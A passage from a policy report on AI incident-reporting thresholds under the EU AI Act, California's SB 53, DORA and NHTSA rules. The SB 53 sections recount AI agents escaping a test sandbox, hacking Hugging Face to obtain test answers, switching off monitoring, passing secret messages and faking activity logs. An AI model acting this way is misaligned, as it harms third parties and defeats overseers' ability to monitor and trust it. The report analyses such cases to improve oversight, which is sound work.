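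Article 55, however, already applies. If the company that runs the chatbot also developed the model, it may have to report the user's serious illness within 15 days under the Code. It doesn't need a vendor to tell it about the illness, and it may still have the conversations. In late 2026, incident reporting therefore covers the general chatbot better than the hiring tool, although the Act treats hiring as the riskier use.

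The company still has to find out that the user is in hospital and decide that the chatbot probably contributed. A user who trusts the chatbot more than his doctors is unlikely to complain about it, so the company will more likely hear from his family, a lawyer or a journalist. If the chatbot runs on a smaller model without systemic risk, neither article requires anyone to report what happened.

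## Critical safety incident reports under California's SB 53

California's reporting law covers fewer companies and much rarer events than the EU AI Act. Senate Bill 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

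*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to get policymakers better evidence, because they may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own safeguards and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

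### Who has to report

The law's scope depends on computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, contains three definitions that determine who must report:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).
- A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained such a model or started to.
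- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 more to update it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model would be a frontier model. A vendor that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the vendor itself used.

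In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below this threshold. They took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer about ways to limit the pace of AI progress.

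backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does. In a reply, the user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold. He guesses that several versions of the mid-sized Opus fall below it.

One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but this doesn't mean it must report incidents involving all its models. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models:

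| Duty | Companies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish basic information when releasing a model | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
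| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Any general-purpose model |

If a Claude model above the threshold escapes Anthropic's control and injures someone, the company must report it, but the law only encourages a report if the model is below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are below the threshold, though their share of conversations could be higher or lower than their share of models.

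This gap matters less if the most dangerous models still need more than 10^26 operations to train. Nesov thinks that training methods became about three times as efficient in 2026, but that a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would probably still need about 10^26. If he is right, such models are already close to the threshold, and further efficiency gains would put them below it.

Outsiders also can't easily check which models the law covers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. An official who relied on outside estimates might therefore expect reports about a model that is exempt. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who falls under them, but only the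 legislature can change them.

### The four categories

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

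SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

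Very few context-dependent failures fit any of these categories. The hiring tool that marks down CVs mentioning parental leave doesn't injure anyone. The medical assistant that stops accounting for a patient's kidney disease after 40 messages and the chatbot that persuades a user to stop taking his medicine may cause serious injuries, but their developers haven't lost control of them in the ordinary sense. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue otherwise.

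Harm to more people wouldn't necessarily make a failure reportable. If the medical assistant injured 60 patients in 60 separate conversations, these would probably count as 60 incidents, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a single serious injury can be enough to require a report.

The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover a context-dependent failure before anyone gets hurt. For example, a model might behave well in ordinary use but tamper with its monitoring during long tasks with unusual tools. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that in October OpenAI reported discovering that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Whether such a discovery is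 reportable depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how strongly the episode indicates catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which covers every general-purpose model and includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage. The rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. These employees can tell the state's attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An Anthropic employee could therefore warn the state about a model that the company has no duty to report on. But an employee whose job is to read ordinary complaints may not qualify for protection.

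### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases. Developers can amend a report if they learn more.

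The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent has escaped control and injured someone, its developer must warn the authorities that it may injure more people. If nobody has been hurt yet, the rule applies only if the case fits the fourth category.

Members of the public who use Cal OES's reporting portal have to explain why the event qualifies, which is difficult without access to the developer's records. A person injured by an AI agent may not know which model the agent used, let alone how many operations the model's training took or whether the developer had lost control of the model. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

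The state keeps most of this information secret. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't use it to get them. Cal OES or the attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reports that these recipients may also get redacted versions. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, but secrecy also means that a developer with a similar model may never learn about the failure.

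From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about incidents for the legislature and the governor. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Cal OES summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it can leave out a report from the public that nobody read.

These summaries may contain very little information, because the law covers so few companies and events. If there is only one incident in a year, almost any description of it could identify the developer. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, as it could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the definition, or that a company failed to report.

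A large frontier developer that doesn't report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but this penalty doesn't apply to them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $15 million.

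The size of the fine may matter less than the chance of getting caught. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If one unreported incident in ten came to light, the expected penalty for not reporting would be at most $100,000. A company might still report to protect its reputation, but then the law would add little to what the company would do anyway.

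Cal OES may designate federal reporting requirements that are at least as strict as SB 53's, and a developer can then comply with those instead. The federal rules needn't require reports to California, so the state could lose its own source of information.

### The Hugging Face breach

The law's first public test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block such attacks. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to OpenAI's test.

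Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to cybersecurity tests.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents.

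At a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the office as later explaining that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is sensible as a general principle, because Cal OES doesn't need to know that somebody stole an AI company's payroll records. But in this case an AI company's own agents attacked somebody else without instructions to do so, and the law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers it is concerned with.

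### Whether OpenAI had to report it

In July, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each of the four categories. They treated the models as frontier models. One of the models was unreleased, but SB 53 also covers internal use.

The first category doesn't apply, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage was far below the thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. The third also requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply even though OpenAI lost control of its agents.

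The fourth category is arguable, and it has three conditions that must all hold.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this may be true, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation showing that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception considerably easier to argue, but it emerged only after Snow had given the state's view.

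The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, this exclusion probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on set tasks and, as far as they know, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which seems too broad.

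Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass injury. But the agents arguably did two things included in the law's definition of catastrophic risk when they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot". The disagreement is about how much a small attack reveals about the chance of a huge one, and the statute gives no method for deciding.

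Requiring all three conditions makes the category narrow even when each is fairly plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer put their chances at 70%, 80% and 30% and treated them as independent. The chance of a duty to report would be about 17%, and the company could reasonably defend a decision not to file. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may not know whether deception occurred until somebody has investigated, although an incident report is supposed to help start the investigation.

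New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, so it would be no clearer under those laws whether the Hugging Face breach was one. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, so the state would learn sooner about incidents that meet the definition.

### How the breach came to light

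No user of ChatGPT could have reported this failure, because it happened in an internal test. The victim, Hugging Face, had no part in the test. It could see the intrusion but not whose agent was responsible, while OpenAI had the records that could connect the attack to its own models. If Hugging Face had filed a report through California's public portal on 16 July, it couldn't have named the developer or shown that a frontier model was involved.

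Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to notice an attack by an AI agent and publicize it. A small business with no security team might have missed the intrusion, or blamed an ordinary hacker and said nothing. The breach became public because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then chose to disclose its own role. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

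Voluntary disclosure let OpenAI influence what others could learn. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report revealed a lot about the agents' behaviour, including that about 700 of them had joined the attack, but the investigators couldn't determine whether OpenAI should have acted on the earlier warning signs.

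A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November suggests that public disclosure was also incomplete. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew of. The count includes incidents that weren't successful attacks on anyone, and no court has tested the allegations.

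One of them concerns 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until staff intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape much faster than any victim's report could have, but nobody outside the company would have known unless OpenAI told them.

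Bonta is suing for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law. He is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and to make each of two defendants pay up to $2,500 for every violation the state proves. OpenAI responds that every major AI lab faces the same challenge and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach. Those reports went beyond what SB 53 would have required even if the breach had clearly been reportable, since the law's form requires little more than a date and a short description.

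According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover the DseWiki episode or the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The confidentiality rules make it very hard for the public to find out.

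### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to set stricter security requirements and to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for behavior such as trying to break into computer systems or reach confidential information.

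Mandatory monitoring would help developers notice failures that no user can see. It wouldn't by itself lead to more reports to the state, because a developer could detect an escape and still conclude that it didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb the cost of compliance. A rule limited to large frontier developers would avoid much of this problem, but it would leave out a small company training an equally dangerous model.

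In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order directing state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order suggests that the state still believed existing law didn't cover these incidents, even after METR and Redwood Research had published their evidence of deception.

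The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with Cal OES and four outside experts. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the report's main proposals on incidents are to require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and to cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two.

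The wider scope would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, but the shorter deadline might have made little difference. If OpenAI announced its role on the day it discovered it, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, two days after the public found out. An earlier report would have been due only if the irregular activity OpenAI saw in May had counted as a loss of control.

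Another proposal, which might do more for detection, would give licensed independent evaluators continuing access to every large frontier developer and let the state see their findings without redactions. A company could then no longer set the limits of an investigation, as OpenAI did. But evaluators may hesitate to upset the companies that hire them. CalMatters quotes a METR employee saying that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report therefore suggests that the state could assign evaluators itself. It also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

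These changes would help very little with most failures that users encounter. CalMatters notes that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, not harms such as automated discrimination and threats to children's mental health. The airline's voucher advice and the hiring tool's treatment of parental leave would remain outside California's reporting system. Incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would too, unless the legislature also changes the definition of a frontier model.

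None of the recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" and the power to shut down dangerous models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

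Wiblin explains that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though they may not all support the strongest rules. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a bill would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

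## How reporting thresholds decide what authorities see

Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 leave most failures unreported because of their reporting thresholds. A reporting threshold is the condition an event must meet before a company has to report it. Anyone who designs one has to make at least five choices. Take the medical assistant that forgets a patient's kidney disease after about 40 messages:

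- Must harm have happened? If so, a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time doesn't count.
- How severe must the harm be? A week in intensive care would probably count, while a day of nausea probably wouldn't.
- How many people must it affect? A threshold of "more than 50" excludes a fault that injures 50.
- How strong must the link to the AI system be? The law can demand proof, a reasonable suspicion, or only the fact that a doctor had used the assistant.
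- Do small events add up? Ten patients with mild symptoms can be ten trivial events or one serious fault.

Severity also depends on who is affected. A chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user with psychosis than to most people, but Gomez and colleagues point out that existing severity scales don't adjust for this. Developers already estimate some users' ages and mental health risks, but they don't use those estimates to rate incidents.

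### Two hundred small harms

Suppose a bank's chatbot misleads 200 customers about their mortgages over five months. Each case costs the bank €600 in refunds, compensation and staff time, so the fault costs €120,000 in total. If the law requires a report only when a single event costs more than €100,000, each case reaches just 0.6% of the threshold, and the authority would hear about none of them even if there were 20,000.

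If the bank must add up cases that share a cause, the 167th case takes the total past €100,000, a little over four months after the first. But the bank has to recognise that they share a cause. If its staff blame an old leaflet for 80 of them, customers' misunderstandings for 70 and fee disputes for 50, the bank has three totals of €48,000, €42,000 and €30,000, none of which it has to report. This is a particular problem for context-dependent failures, because people often discover the shared trigger last.

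### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built a set of criteria for AI incidents and ran ten cases through it to see where it broke down. Their framework decides whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to a national authority. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
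3. Does the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it needs an immediate response, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least 4 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
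7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each of the ten cases results in "escalate", "alert" (countries should share information or offer support) or "discard". The table groups the cases by what mainly decided the result.

| Type of case | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, with a clear role for AI | State-backed cyber-espionage with Claude Code; Russian influence campaigns; propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |
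| Many smaller harms | Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Warning signs with limited harm | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| AI not shown to be a cause | An alleged ricin plot; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
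| Excluded from scope | Military targeting | Discard |

The framework worked best on severe events in which AI's role was clear. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to assess. At the peak, Grok's users, acting independently, made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and no single image would have passed the severity test. Both cases were escalated only because criterion 4 allowed the researchers to assess many small harms together.

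The scoring is a little puzzling because criterion 5 requires a severity of at least 4, but neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's quantified descriptions. They seem to have relied on their own judgement that the combined harm was severe.

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead to under-detection:

1. Some rules wait for confirmed harm when the developer can see only the danger. If a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the developer may have the conversation but will not see the attack. International health rules avoid this problem by making countries report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
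2. Rules judge incidents one at a time, so they miss harm that accumulates.
3. Some thresholds are hard to apply. Developers have no measurable definition of "serious harm to a person's health". To apply the EU's category for breaches of fundamental rights, they would have to translate every relevant law into signs they can find in their data.
4. Rules look for an event with a beginning and an end, and a standing condition has neither.

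The fourth pattern probably matters most for AI assistants, but the paper slightly overstates the problem when it calls such harms invisible to current criteria. If a chatbot contributes to one user's death or serious illness, that case alone can meet the EU definition. The EU rules miss the much larger number of users who end up slightly worse off.

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as the statute's text on AGORA and a California State Assembly committee analysis confirm. The paper is also wrong to include property damage, which is part of the wider definition in the whistleblower rules. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a theft if the thief used the weights to cause $900 million in damage without hurting anyone.

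However, SB 53 is broader than the paper's description of its numerical thresholds suggests, because a single injury is enough to require a report if a developer loses control of a frontier model.

The test has several limits. The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover particular types of risk, so five escalations out of ten is not a detection rate. Two of the ten share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The researchers applied criteria they designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The paper gives results only for their own framework, not for the EU or Californian definitions. Its criticism of those laws comes from comparing the texts, which can reveal a gap but not how many incidents fall into it.

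### DORA's moderate thresholds

The EU's rules for the financial sector avoid some of these problems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial companies report major incidents in their information and communication technology (ICT). The test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve malicious access that may lead to data losses or meet at least two of these thresholds:

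| Aspect | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a damaging loss of clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for important services |
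| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | A loss of data, or of its accuracy or secrecy, that harms the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A company that doesn't know how many clients an incident affected must estimate the number, and can't use uncertainty as a reason not to report. Repeated complaints also count towards the reporting threshold, so problems that users notice can help trigger a mandatory report. The definitions of a serious incident in the AI Act and a critical safety incident in SB 53 don't mention complaints.

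DORA also counts small incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria above. Companies must check for such incidents every month, but the smallest companies are exempt from the rule. The EU's general cybersecurity rules contain a very similar test, which Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces.

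The bank's 200 misled customers could meet these thresholds, since the cases cost more than €100,000 and led to repeated complaints about a supervised service. But DORA covers only incidents that compromise the security of a company's network and information systems, and a chatbot that runs normally while giving bad advice may not qualify. Each company also checks only its own incidents, so if the same fault caused one case at each of 200 banks, no bank would have other cases to add to its own.

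DORA's first results suggest that moderate thresholds need not produce an overwhelming number of reports. Companies reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per company, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026).

The numbers are less useful for comparing sectors. FOW (2026) reports that more than 60% of the incidents occurred at credit institutions, mainly banks. The supervisors attribute this partly to reporting rules that existed before DORA, so banks may have had more practice at reporting. In their *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities expect significant improvements in the quality and comparability of the data, which implies that both still need to improve.

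### Crash reports for automated driving

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has set a much lower threshold for automated driving. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, currently requires 106 named companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout.

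NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report other automated driving crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

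The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and doesn't have to decide whether the software caused it. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, so it can't postpone a report by disputing the facts. The penalty for not reporting can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

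A similar trigger would be hard to design for chatbots. A death soon after a chatbot conversation is much weaker evidence that the software contributed than a crash that happens while software is steering the car. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, roughly as many as ChatGPT had in late 2025, and one in 200 of them dies each year from any cause. About 77,000 would then die in an average week. If the law required a report on each death, the few to which the chatbot had contributed would be almost impossible to find. The trigger would need a closer link, such as a conversation about the same kind of harm that later occurred.

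Before NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order in 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, all automated driving crashes however small the damage, and crashes that another company had already reported.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the changes. The agency often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and companies usually contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes. Duplicate reports had little value for investigators and sometimes confused them. NHTSA now estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, partly because of the changes.

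One saving is that companies no longer confirm every month that they had nothing to report. This makes the data harder to interpret, because a company that files no report may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems. These are forecasts based on past reports, and the agency calls the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate. They don't show which technology is safer. Apart from the different thresholds, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists several biases in the data:

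- Companies don't have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.
- Some vehicles send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. The maker of a less connected Level 2 vehicle may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on.
- Companies have sometimes recorded the wrong type of system.
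- Several reports can describe one crash, and NHTSA can't always match them.

A manufacturer that collects better data can look more dangerous than its competitors. The same would be true of AI developers, some of which can read far more of their customers' conversations than others. Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't correct this, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about.

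### Reports triggered by a rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a company measures how often a certain harm occurs and reports when the rate rises abnormally or passes an agreed limit. Financial companies already monitor fraud losses this way.

The main advantage of a reporting threshold is that nobody has to report every case. An estimate based on Claude's logs, for example, put the number of conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs at about 76,000 a day on a large service. NHTSA allows two hours of work for a crash report. Reporting each conversation at that rate would take 152,000 hours a day, or the work of 19,000 full-time employees.

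Suppose instead that a developer checks a random sample of one million conversations each week and normally finds a certain harm in 500 of them, or 0.05%. Under the Poisson assumption used earlier, the standard deviation is about 22. If the developer must report any count more than three standard deviations above normal, it must report counts above 567. An update that raises the rate to 0.06% would produce about 600 cases and probably trigger a report within a week, even if no single case was serious.

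A rule like this can miss gradual change. If the rate rises by 1% a week and the developer always compares it with the previous week, the first expected increase is five cases, far too few to stand out. But after a year, the rate would be 68% higher. A fixed ceiling of 0.07% would catch the rise after about 34 weeks. It would also catch a harm that had been common from the start and never changed.

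The rate can also fall while total harm grows, as in Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbot conversations about suicide. A trigger based only on the rate would have produced no report, so the rule should cover the total too.

Gomez and colleagues want developers to agree on categories of harm first, then measure them continuously, and then set limits. Otherwise each developer would choose its own baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures, but these cover overlapping but different problems, so nobody can combine the figures. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice require providers to monitor their systems after release but don't specify how to analyse the data.

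California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also requires regular figures, but operators must report them whether they rise or fall. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year, starting in July 2027. They must state how often they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report doesn't include the number of users or conversations.

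The figure also counts only the times a safeguard worked. If a chatbot stopped recognising suicidal users, it would make fewer referrals, and a reader of the annual report might think the problem had shrunk.

### Near misses and the cost of a low threshold

A threshold can also cover events that harmed nobody. Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, counts near misses as incidents. Reports would give standard information about each event, including technical data and the surrounding context.

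One reason to count near misses is that authorities would see patterns sooner. Suppose the medical assistant injures one patient a year, and pharmacists catch another ten of its mistakes. An authority that needs two reports to see a pattern would wait about two years if only injuries counted, but just over two months if near misses counted too. Even if companies reported only one near miss in ten, the wait would fall to about a year. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near-miss reports systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. International aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses, which gives people less reason to hide them.

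A near miss is much harder to define for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because almost any wrong answer could have hurt somebody in other circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A vague definition could bring in thousands of reports about answers that nobody acted on, and the authority would have to read them all to find the few that mattered. DORA takes a cautious approach by letting companies report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident, without requiring them to.

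Broad reporting duties also take companies time to meet. NHTSA expects the burden on small companies to be proportionately lower because they have fewer vehicles and therefore fewer crashes to report.

A more serious objection is that a broad duty may discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that searches its logs carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't search. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to do them badly or skip them. They recommend setting minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. NHTSA's rule on unverified complaints also helps, since a company that neglects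 its own data still has to report what customers tell it.

Arnold and Llerena would also change the threshold. They want companies to report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. This threshold would clearly include the Hugging Face breach and wouldn't require proof of injury or deception. However, "unexpected" is no easier to test than "serious harm", and the developer would be the first to judge whether an event was unexpected. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the definition, partly so that companies can stop reporting events that everyone already understands.

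The most practical compromise is to ask for very little at first. When fast reporting would interfere with stopping an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials request it. An authority could use the same approach to keep a low threshold manageable. Suppose 1,000 events a year qualify, a notice takes one hour and a full report takes 40. Full reports on all of them would take companies 40,000 hours. If the authority requested full reports on only 5%, the notices and reports together would take 3,000 hours.

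DORA already requires companies to report incidents in stages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.10.2024* (2024) sets out what the initial notification, intermediate report and final report must include and when each is due.

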